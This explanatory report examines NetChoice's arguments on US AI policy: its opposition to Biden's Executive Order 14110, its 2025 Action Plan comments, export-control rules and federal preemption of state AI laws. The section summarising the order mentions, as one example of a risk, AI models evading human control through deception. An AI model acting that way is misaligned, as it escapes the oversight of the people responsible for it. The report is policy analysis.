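# NetChoice's positions on federal AI policy and executive orders

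## NetChoice and its opposition to Biden's 2023 AI order

NetChoice is a US trade association of internet and technology companies, based in Washington, DC. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta (The Washington Times, 2023). Its stated mission is to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and for free expression", which it pursues by lobbying Congress and state legislatures, filing comments with federal agencies and challenging state internet laws in court.

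Carl Szabo, the vice president and general counsel, spoke for NetChoice on AI for most of Joe Biden's presidency. NetChoice later announced that his last day would be September 20, 2024. Patrick Hedger, the director of policy, wrote its March 2025 filing on the Trump administration's AI plans, and Steve DelBianco, the president and chief executive, has also signed AI filings. Szabo and Hedger both included a footnote in their submissions saying that NetChoice's views are not necessarily those of its members. Such footnotes are common among trade associations, but this one is relevant because some NetChoice members also belonged to groups that welcomed the order Szabo was attacking.

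An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new law, so any duty it places on a private company must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. A later president can revoke it. Agencies carrying out an order usually publish a draft rule or a set of questions first, and anyone may comment in writing before the agency decides. NTIA (2023), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, counted roughly 1,447 comments on a single request about AI accountability. Preemption, which matters more in NetChoice's later filings, is the displacement of state law by federal law. *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Hedger, 2025) describes an example from a model privacy bill that NetChoice drafted, in which one clause would supersede state privacy laws and leave a single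 national standard.

### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023) assign tasks to federal agencies, such as hiring AI staff, speeding up visas for researchers and studying the labor market. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA policy database, classifies the order as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

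In section 4.2, the short part of the order that applied directly to AI developers, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who owned the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and their measures against theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about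 industries important to national defense.

The reporting requirements were based on computing power. Until Commerce set its own conditions, they covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general model threshold. In a proposed rule published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security judged that that threshold lay above "all or virtually all models in use" and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds.

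Biden also ordered several agencies to issue guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-team testing and a generative-AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring systems, and the housing department was to explain how fair-housing and credit-reporting law applies to tenant-screening software.

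### The objections of October 30, 2023

NetChoice responded the same day with *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. In it, Szabo argued against the order in two short paragraphs and cited none of its sections.

Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" but did not explain how it would work. Ten months later NetChoice's president did, in *NetChoice Comments on the Jul-2024 NIST AI Safety Paper* (DelBianco, 2024), which lists the ways voluntary NIST guidance can end up binding companies. Federal agencies write it into purchasing contracts, states copy it into law, and judges consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Foreign regulators borrow it, and investors and insurers demand compliance. DelBianco gave no example of this happening with AI guidance, so the list is a prediction based on how NIST standards have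 worked elsewhere.

The order's text supports the charge better than either man did. In Section 4.3, Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to work NIST's voluntary framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. He then directed officials to take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". He also asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changes based on new guidance about labeling AI content. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the same danger on the day of the signing, and The Washington Times quoted his warning of a "back-door regulatory regime for AI". The order did create a way for voluntary guidelines to become compulsory, but "back-door" seems wrong because Biden announced this in print, and an agency would still have needed authority from an existing statute to impose a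 mandate.

In October 2023, Szabo said Biden was using AI concerns as an excuse to expand the president's power over the economy. By March 2024, he was calling the order unconstitutional. In *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, Szabo (2024) told a House subcommittee that Biden had usurped the role of Congress and violated the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims powers of vast economic and political significance.

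This objection is hard to sustain for most of the order, because a president who tells NIST to write voluntary guidance is not legislating. It is more serious when applied to the reporting requirement, but Szabo left out the statute behind that requirement, the Defense Production Act, and argued as though Congress had passed no law at all. The act lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the government needs to know which advanced models exist, how reliable they are and how well their developers guard them. It is debatable whether a law about industrial readiness covers a standing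 program of safety reports, and a judge might have ruled that it doesn't, but that dispute would have been about the scope of an existing statute.

He also predicted that the order would keep new companies out of the market. In his House testimony he added that it would consolidate power in "a few large tech giants". NetChoice's own members include Amazon, Google and Meta, but that does not make the argument wrong. Compliance costs do weigh more on small firms, but the reporting requirement barely affected them. The Bureau described the companies above the thresholds as well-resourced technology firms and estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower and might have covered a smaller laboratory, but the Bureau left those models to a separate survey.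 In the order, Biden also told agencies to promote competition in AI and offered small firms some help, including up to $2 million in prize money for business accelerators, a small sum. The objection is stronger when applied to the indirect route that DelBianco described. If judges came to treat NIST's guidance as the standard of reasonable care, start-ups would have to meet the same standard as Google.

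The boldest claim was that the order exposed "any investment in AI" to closure at "the whims of government bureaucrats". The reporting provisions do not support this. They required no license or approval and gave no official the power to halt a training run or a release. A company with alarming test results had to report them but could then release the model. The closest thing to a cut-off was Biden's instruction to Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to bar foreign resellers that failed to report large training runs by foreign customers. NIST's later draft advised developers to "Stop development if a model displays significant misuse risk", which DelBianco quoted with alarm, but they were free to ignore this advice.

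Biden also asked Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, so Szabo could reply with some justification that investors fear what the reporting requirements might become. But the possibility of a future rule does not leave "any investment" to an official's discretion.

Investment figures cannot settle whether Szabo is right. According to Hedger, Google had put $3 billion into the AI developer Anthropic by March 2025, including $1 billion two days after Donald Trump's inauguration. The other $2 billion therefore dates from Biden's presidency. A boom in total US investment during 2024 would weaken Szabo's case but not refute it, because the money could have come in despite the order. A slump would not have proved him right either, because many other factors affect investment.

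The order also had little time to do harm or good, because Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Commerce had sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, but the rule requiring regular quarterly reports was still a proposal that autumn. If Homeland Security met its deadline for the infrastructure guidelines, steps toward making them compulsory were due in late December 2024, four weeks before the revocation. By the time a House subcommittee reviewed the order, NetChoice had shifted to conditional warnings. Its *Biden’s AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight* warned of what would follow if Biden implemented the order as he wished.

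### The claim that existing law already covers AI

NetChoice bases its objections on the claim that the United States already regulates AI. Szabo told the House subcommittee that "hundreds of laws" apply to AI and that an AI system must follow the same rules as any other tool in its sector. A hospital's system falls under HIPAA, the health-privacy law, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidelines. A lender must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a school must follow FERPA, which protects student records. Across sectors, the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act restrict discrimination, and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Hedger gave much the same list a year later and added state consumer-protection and civil-rights laws.

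Szabo's test case was the fake Biden robocall that reached New Hampshire voters before the Democratic primary. Pindrop, a voice-authentication company, traced the audio to software from the AI firm ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. State and federal authorities opened investigations under existing laws. Federal robocall law alone provides damages of $500 to $1,500 per illegal call. This is a fair example for NetChoice to use, although tracing the audio depended on private companies that chose to help.

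Neither Szabo nor Hedger claimed that existing law covers every harm from AI. Szabo named two gaps, AI-altered sexual images of real children and sexual deepfakes of adults who have not consented, and he brought draft bills for both. His accusation that Biden added new rules "instead of examining how these existing rules can be applied" was weaker, because the order repeatedly does examine this. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights law in cases involving AI, and he encouraged independent regulators to clarify where their current rules apply to it. Both sides agreed that existing law applies to AI but disagreed about whether it is enough.

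A bank might train a model on its past mortgage decisions and use it to screen new applicants. Even if the model's inputs include where applicants live but not their race, it could reject Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. NetChoice's argument works well in this case because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act apply to the bank whatever tool it uses, and no legislature has to define "artificial intelligence" first. If the bank advertises the model as free of bias, Section 5 of the FTC Act applies too.

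A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, so only someone who can test the model on many applicants can detect a pattern of bias. Biden's order addressed this by encouraging two financial regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias. Szabo's argument also depends on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can still be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. When regulators or courts read that doctrine narrowly, the existing law he relied on covers fewer cases.

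A developer's testers might discover, a month before release, that a new model can guide a non-expert toward making a biological weapon. Lending and health care laws would not cover this case. Section 5 prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, but it is unclear whether keeping quiet about a model that has not yet been sold would count as one. Criminal law would punish whoever built the weapon, but only afterwards. Biden's order would have required the developer to report the finding if the model was above the threshold, though the government could not have blocked the release. The June 2026 order addresses the same gap through voluntary government access to frontier models, according to its text in the Federal Register.

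*Comment of NetChoice* (Szabo, 2024), filed with the Commerce Department in April 2024, argued that almost any model could in theory be misused, that it is difficult to judge which ones are truly dangerous, and that the government should therefore look for "actual malicious conduct". DelBianco made the same argument in commenting on a NIST draft about serious misuse, in which NIST concedes that it is hard to emulate people who would misuse a model. He added that a rule of avoiding risk in advance would have prevented much of American industrial development. This reasoning suits frequent, reversible harms such as fraud, where the law can catch up after the first cases, but is much less suitable where the first case might be a catastrophe. DelBianco nonetheless repeated Szabo's assurance that current law is largely "well-equipped to prevent and remedy the highest-risk AI failures", though the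 statutes he named concern matters such as health records, credit and school files.

### What NetChoice asked agencies to do

The April 2024 filing concerned a rule that grew out of the order. Commerce wanted US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when foreigners used their services to train large AI models. The rule would have applied to NetChoice members Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud computing. Szabo asked Commerce to drop the technical criteria for suspicious models and have providers report known or suspected malicious activity, whether or not it involved AI. He wanted identity checks only for high-risk foreign customers, with voluntary industry practices for the rest, and warned that customers would otherwise move to foreign providers. He also used a full section to urge the government to depend less on Microsoft, which competes with Amazon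 and Google in cloud computing. Szabo rejected an "FDA for AI" in the filing, but one footnote cites a WIRED article titled *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* in support.

*Comments on FCC Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Szabo, 2024), filed in August, opposed a Federal Communications Commission plan to require disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements. Its specific criticism is good, because the FCC's definition covered any image, audio or video made with "computational technology". A candidate filmed in front of a green screen might have needed a label that viewers would read as "fake". Much of the rest repeats the House testimony almost word for word, and one sentence still refers to what "Texas should address", although the filing is to a federal agency.

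DelBianco's September comment to NIST reuses the same material, including the passage on the FCC's definition, and adds a legal argument. He wrote that NIST's statute authorizes voluntary technical standards but nothing like a framework for AI development, so such restrictions must come from Congress. He cited Supreme Court decisions that limit agencies' power, but those decisions concern agencies that claim legal authority over others, and NIST claimed none. His argument therefore holds only if voluntary guidance is compulsory in practice. He asked NIST to reject "reactive, heavy-handed proposals" and to work with Congress and industry, but did not suggest how a developer should handle a model that shows dangerous capabilities.

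### How others received the order

NetChoice was among the order's harsher business critics. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Tom Quaadman called the order a step toward a sound, risk-based framework and praised its plans for skilled workers and faster standards. His complaints were narrower than Szabo's. He said that the short, overlapping deadlines would leave little room for public input, and that the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should not treat the order as "a license to do as they please". Like Szabo, he cited the major questions doctrine, but as a limit on what agencies might do next. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large models, the Chamber's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended annual ones.

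The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) was "pleased with much of" the order and approved of its focus on high-risk models. But it thought the requirements on companies were poorly matched to those risks, and it disliked the instruction to the Federal Trade Commission to look into competition in AI markets. Its criticism is close to Szabo's concern about innovation, but SIIA did not claim that officials could shut anyone down.

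Accountable Tech, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, applauded the order. In its *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023), director Nicole Gill praised "premarket testing requirements". This overstates the order, much as Szabo did in opposing it, because Biden required developers to report test results but did not make release depend on them. Gill agreed with NetChoice that lasting rules must come from Congress, and the group's policy framework begins with vigorous enforcement of existing law. The group then departs completely from NetChoice's position by asking companies to prove at each stage that their systems are not harmful.

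Axios noted that Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order. A large company can fund several associations that take different positions, so Szabo's statement is poor evidence of what any one member wanted. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said only that the company was reviewing the order and was confident its existing practices would align with it.

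## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the removal of Biden-era rules

Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. NetChoice welcomed the move in a statement that also covered his orders on energy and online speech. DelBianco praised Trump for "repealing Biden's restrictive rules on energy production and AI development". This overstates how much AI regulation there was to repeal, because the quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal.

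The revocation did not undo work that agencies had already finished. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, predicted in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. On January 23, Trump issued a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. In February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain.

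### The March 2025 comment

NetChoice replied on March 14. Hedger argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, had shown how fragile the American lead was, and that the best response was to keep the approach that had built the US internet industry. He summarized that approach in two principles. Under permissionless innovation, new technology is allowed by default unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm. Under regulatory humility, regulators wait for problems to appear instead of trying to predict misuse, then write targeted rules for the affected sector. As an example, he argued that the Ford Model T could not have launched today's car industry if it had faced all of today's car regulations.

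The two principles are hard to apply together. Permissionless innovation makes an exception for serious harm, but someone has to look for evidence of that harm, and regulatory humility discourages regulators from looking early. The evidence of harm from cars came from accidents, but for a model that could help someone build a weapon, it would have to come from tests before release.

Hedger then made six requests, three for the administration to act on immediately and three for it to pursue with Congress. He first asked Trump to replace Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office. The order offered federal land and faster permits for data centers and their power supply. Hedger supported this but objected to the conditions, which included prevailing wages, clean energy, climate studies and quotas for domestic chips that he doubted US suppliers could fill. He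 compared the order to Biden's broadband and car-charger programs, which he said had achieved little with tens of billions of dollars. The comparison is loose because a company that disliked the conditions could build its data center on private land.

He also wanted the administration to settle antitrust cases against large companies that invest in AI. His main example was the federal case over Google's dominance in search. In November 2024, Biden's Justice Department asked the court to ban Google from owning a stake in any rival AI product that answers users' queries. Hedger wrote that Google would have had to pull its $3 billion from Anthropic. But Google could have complied by selling its stake to another investor, which would have left the money in Anthropic, though Anthropic would have lost a willing source of further funding. Hedger acknowledged that Trump's Justice Department had already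 dropped the demand, but he still objected to proposed limits on Google favoring its own AI in its other products, although such limits would help rival AI companies reach users.

The third request concerned the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the government before large mergers. Biden's officials had lengthened the notification form and stopped clearing simple deals early. Hedger reasoned that investors fund start-ups because they expect to sell their shares later. Companies now go public later and at larger sizes, so a sale to a bigger company is often the realistic way to do that, and slower reviews make investors more cautious. His examples of successful acquisitions were Android, YouTube and Instagram, all bought by Google or Meta. He wrote that the changes had more than quadrupled the paperwork and added $350 million in costs. His only source for these figures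 was NetChoice's own 2023 comment on the proposed form. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cut the form back before adopting it in October 2024.

Hedger argued for a national privacy law because AI models need data and the rules for collecting it differ from state to state. NetChoice's model bill would let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and companies could demonstrate compliance by following approved industry guidelines. The bill would also preempt state laws. Preemption reduces compliance costs whether the national standard is strict or lenient, so differences between state rules are not a reason to make the standard as light as NetChoice's.

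On tax, Hedger asked for full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it. A profitable company that spends $100 million on servers saves $21 million in federal tax with or without full expensing, but full expensing gives it the whole saving at once. Hedger compared this with deductions spread "over decades", which exaggerates the benefit for servers, because companies normally write off computers over about five years. He also asked for the return of the research tax credit, although it was still in force. Companies had instead lost the right to deduct research spending immediately, in 2022.

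His last request, to enforce existing law before writing new rules, repeated NetChoice's argument against the Biden order. As evidence that existing law works, he cited FTC actions against companies that had made false claims about AI products or mishandled sensitive data.

Two of NetChoice's six requests were fully met. Congress restored full expensing in the tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on July 23 in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), came out the same day and partly met the request on existing law. NetChoice reported on three of the other requests in its next filing to OSTP, *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025), dated October 27.

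| Request | Outcome | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data-center order | Met. The White House order also offers large projects financial support and faster environmental reviews. | July 2025 |
| Settle antitrust cases | Not met. A judge rejected the toughest remedies against Google, but Hedger complained that many Biden-era cases continued. | October 2025 |
| Undo the merger-filing changes | Partly met. Hedger reported that agencies had reversed the policies on early clearance and warning letters but kept the new form and Biden's merger guidelines. | October 2025 |
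| Pass a national privacy law | Not met. Hedger repeated the request. | October 2025 |
| Restore full expensing | Met. Congress restored it for equipment and domestic research. | July 2025 |
| Enforce existing law | Mixed. The plan in AGORA supports testing AI systems for compliance with existing law, but also calls for a review of FTC cases that may burden AI. | July 2025 |

In the Google case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in September 2025 that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" by creating new competition for search. Hedger concluded that other antitrust cases also relied on obsolete market definitions. That goes too far, because a finding about search is weak evidence about online retail or social networks. Google also still faced remedies. According to the title of the Congressional Research Service report that Hedger cites, the court endorsed behavioral remedies, which restrict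 a company's conduct without breaking it up.

### Who gains from the requests

NetChoice's members would benefit directly from weaker antitrust enforcement, easier mergers and lower taxes on investment. In the same consultation, the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, instead asked OSTP for measures against abusive dominance and warned that AI "risks being captured by Big Tech", according to a roundup of the comments by Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

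Hedger answered that AI needs large companies. He wrote that early advances had drawn on capital, data and knowledge that "only the major technology companies can provide". Google's investment in Anthropic supports this, and it is a good reason to be careful about banning such investments, but a much weaker reason to settle cases about how the same companies treat competitors in search, advertising or retail. His argument is also hard to reconcile with Szabo's testimony a year earlier, when he attacked the Biden order for consolidating power in "a few large tech giants".

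The tax request has a similar problem. Full expensing is open to any business, but an immediate deduction is worth most to a company with large taxable profits. Google and Meta can use it immediately, while a start-up that is losing money has no tax bill to reduce and must carry the deduction forward.

### NetChoice's praise for the AI Action Plan

The plan contains more than 90 federal policy goals, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. They cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. NetChoice applauded the plan on the day of its release. Hedger called the difference between the two administrations "effectively night and day". He said Biden had tried to "command and control" the sector, while Trump was asking where government could help and would otherwise "get out of the way". NetChoice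 also praised the plan's support for energy production, exports and cybersecurity.

NetChoice also praised Trump for aiming to "unwind" FTC investigations begun under Biden, which it called part of a "radical progressive antitrust agenda". The plan is more cautious but also broader, directing officials to review those investigations for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" and to seek changes to past orders and settlements where appropriate. Its wording does not limit the review to antitrust, so it could also cover a case against a company that lied about its AI product, the kind Hedger had cited in March to show that existing law was working. ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, warned that the plan could weaken consumer protection and lead to "renewed consolidation among tech giants". Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* noted that the FTC was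 still pursuing several major lawsuits against large technology companies at the time.

The statement did not mention the plan's section on the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The plan says these models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate them in partnership with their developers. Because American models are the most advanced, officials expected the tests to show what foreign adversaries would soon be able to do. The plan does not make this testing compulsory, so NetChoice could support it while still opposing mandates. But the testing would have the government look for harms before they occur, which conflicts with the regulatory humility Hedger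 favors.

Other parts of the plan are even less consistent with "get out of the way". The plan would require institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and other genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. It calls for stronger controls on chip exports and suggests using location checks to find chips that have reached prohibited countries. It also says the government should buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That would give officials a say over the content of products that NetChoice's members sell, but the statement did not mention it.

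Others who welcomed the plan did discuss its safety measures. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) put the evaluation of frontier models first. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* reprinted Hedger's praise alongside a statement from Anthropic, which welcomed stronger safety testing and asked the administration to maintain strong export controls.

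### The October 2025 comment and dormant guidance

The plan told OSTP to ask businesses which federal rules were holding back AI, and the office did so in September 2025. In his October reply, Hedger argued that a policy can do damage even when nobody enforces it, because companies do not know whether a future president will revive it, and states or foreign governments may copy it. He therefore wanted agencies to review the remaining Biden-era policies, including the voluntary commitments AI companies had made under Biden, and formally withdraw or replace them where appropriate.

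Hedger listed more than two dozen tasks from the Biden order that could be withdrawn. Many were one-off reports to the president on subjects such as AI's effect on the labor market, which impose no duties once finished. He did not explain how any of the tasks was hurting a company.

His best example was the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of an AI system. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI required businesses that use such systems or offer them to customers to have a risk-management program that took the framework into account. The law also helped companies, which could use compliance with the framework as a defense if the state took action against them. An employer using AI to screen job applicants in Denver would therefore have a strong legal reason to follow the framework. DelBianco had predicted in 2024 that states would copy NIST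 guidance into law, and Colorado had already done so, although its legislature later postponed the law to June 2026.

The AI Action Plan had already directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Hedger asked OSTP to make sure this work was under way, and argued that a revised framework could make state laws more consistent. The effect would probably be small. Colorado's law was about discrimination by AI systems, so the Denver employer would still have had to check for it even if NIST deleted the word "diversity" from its framework.

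Hedger supported his claim about state laws with a passage from a law firm's article of September 11, 2024. The passage says that California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, "requires" developers to consider NIST guidance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill 18 days after the article appeared, so it was not law when Hedger quoted the passage a year later. The mistake does not affect the passage's Colorado example.

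His evidence on Europe is also weak. He wrote that compliance accounts for 45 percent of European start-ups' technology costs and that nearly two-thirds of start-ups are delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. The figures come from a survey that Amazon Web Services commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners. Hedger named both companies in a footnote but did not mention that Amazon is a NetChoice member. He used the figures against the EU's AI Act, but most of the Act's requirements had not yet taken effect in 2025. If the start-ups estimated correctly, much of the 45 percent must have come from other laws, though some companies may have been preparing early.

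Hedger also wanted the Labor Department to formally withdraw a smaller target, its principles on AI and workers. The department had published them under the Biden order and later removed them from its website. Hedger called them well-intentioned but vague, and said their firmest parts merely repeated existing civil-rights and labor law. If he was right about their content, withdrawal would change little, since employers would still have to obey those laws.

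### The rule on exporting chips and models

Hedger also asked the Commerce Department to finish repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, a request he had not made in March. Biden's officials published the rule in January 2025 to control the spread of the most advanced AI and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), to reduce national security risks. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the rule required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. It included some exceptions and an easier route for approved data centers in countries that raised no security concerns. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

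Hedger gave five reasons for selling American AI abroad. Foreign markets provide data in more languages, and more users generate more data for improving the product. Local data centers give faster responses and satisfy laws that require data to stay in the country. American standards spread with American products. Four are advantages for the companies, and only the last is mainly about the national interest. Hedger added that the United States would win the AI race if, in the words of White House adviser David Sacks, the "whole world consolidates around the American tech stack".

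None of this answers the concern that exported chips could end up in China. Hedger called it a "simple truth" that AI systems improve with more computing power, which is also the best argument for keeping chips away from a rival. In the March consultation, Anthropic and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had urged action against chip smuggling, while the Center for Data Innovation argued that existing controls hurt US companies without slowing China much. Google, a NetChoice member, wanted any new rule to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

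Hedger was right about the delay. In May 2026 the GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, a year after Commerce had told its staff not to enforce it. Exporters who acted on the announcement had only a press release to rely on, because the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

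The formal repeal came in November 2026, more than a year after Hedger's request (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, which took effect on November 19. It restored earlier license requirements and added new ones for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, which should help Amazon and Google build data centers in those countries.

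But the new rule also requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, said this would stop customers from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips. In its April 2024 filing, NetChoice had resisted closer checks on foreign cloud customers. The administration it had praised for not interfering was now restricting whom cloud companies could serve.

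## Federal action against state AI laws

State legislatures were proposing AI rules while NetChoice was asking federal agencies to withdraw existing rules. NetChoice wanted Congress to replace the state rules with a single national rule.

### The case for one national rule

NetChoice's main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would be a "compliance nightmare" for small businesses trying to overtake large ones. It gave this warning in *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, published on the day of a House hearing in spring 2025. The argument is plausible because a start-up that sells a résumé-screening tool online may have customers in many states within weeks, and the cost of checking each state's law burdens a company with ten employees more than it burdens Google.

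NetChoice cited as evidence the more than 1,000 AI bills that states had introduced in 2025. But a bill imposes no duties until it passes, and most do not. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted by the middle of that year, roughly one for every ten bills. Even the number of enacted measures is a poor measure of costs, because one strict law in a large state could cost a start-up a lot, while a law on how state agencies use AI would cost it nothing.

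Hedger also argued that AI tools are interstate commerce, so the federal government should regulate them. The Constitution lets Congress set a national rule, but until Congress acts, states can usually regulate what companies sell within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although most of the farms are in other states. Hedger's argument is stronger for training than for use. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training could affect customers everywhere, whereas a Denver employer's use of AI to choose staff is much more local.

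NetChoice backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that House Republicans put in their 2025 budget bill, saying it would "supercharge America's AI development". On its own, the moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating a national one, though Hedger also urged Congress to legislate along the lines of a House task force report. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill. A later attempt to add it to a defense bill also failed, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

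### How the state-law order works

Trump then tried to do much of this through Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), makes the same argument about start-ups and a "patchwork" of state rules.

Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

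Two of the other measures depend on that list. States on it would lose federal broadband funds meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allows. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. Trump also told agencies to see whether they could deny discretionary grants to states that pass such laws, unless the states agree not to enforce them while they receive the money. This could work without a court ruling, because a state that needs the money might give up its law.

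The FTC had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws but exempt those on child safety, state purchasing and most aspects of data centers.

The order does not cancel any state law. Canceling one would take a court ruling, an act of Congress or a binding rule from an agency with the power to preempt. Yet NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, published the same day, said the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules" while Congress worked on national ones. It also said Trump had told the FCC to develop transparency rules, when he had only told it to consider whether to adopt them. NetChoice had opposed the FCC's 2024 plan for political advertisements, but it probably liked this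 standard because a federal rule could replace state requirements.

### The March 2026 framework and age checks

The White House released the legislative proposal, its *National Policy Framework* (2026), in March 2026. It recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and control over zoning and their own use of AI. In NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, Hedger called the framework "a positive step forward".

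Hedger had one reservation, about the framework's request that Congress require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use. He warned that ID mandates would unconstitutionally restrict access to lawful speech and endanger the privacy of users of all ages, and he pointed to NetChoice's lawsuits in Arkansas, California and Ohio. In the framework's only example, a parent vouches for a child's age, which is much milder than an ID mandate. But a service has to find out which users are children before it can ask their parents, and lawmakers who think a parent's word is too easy to evade could demand documents instead.

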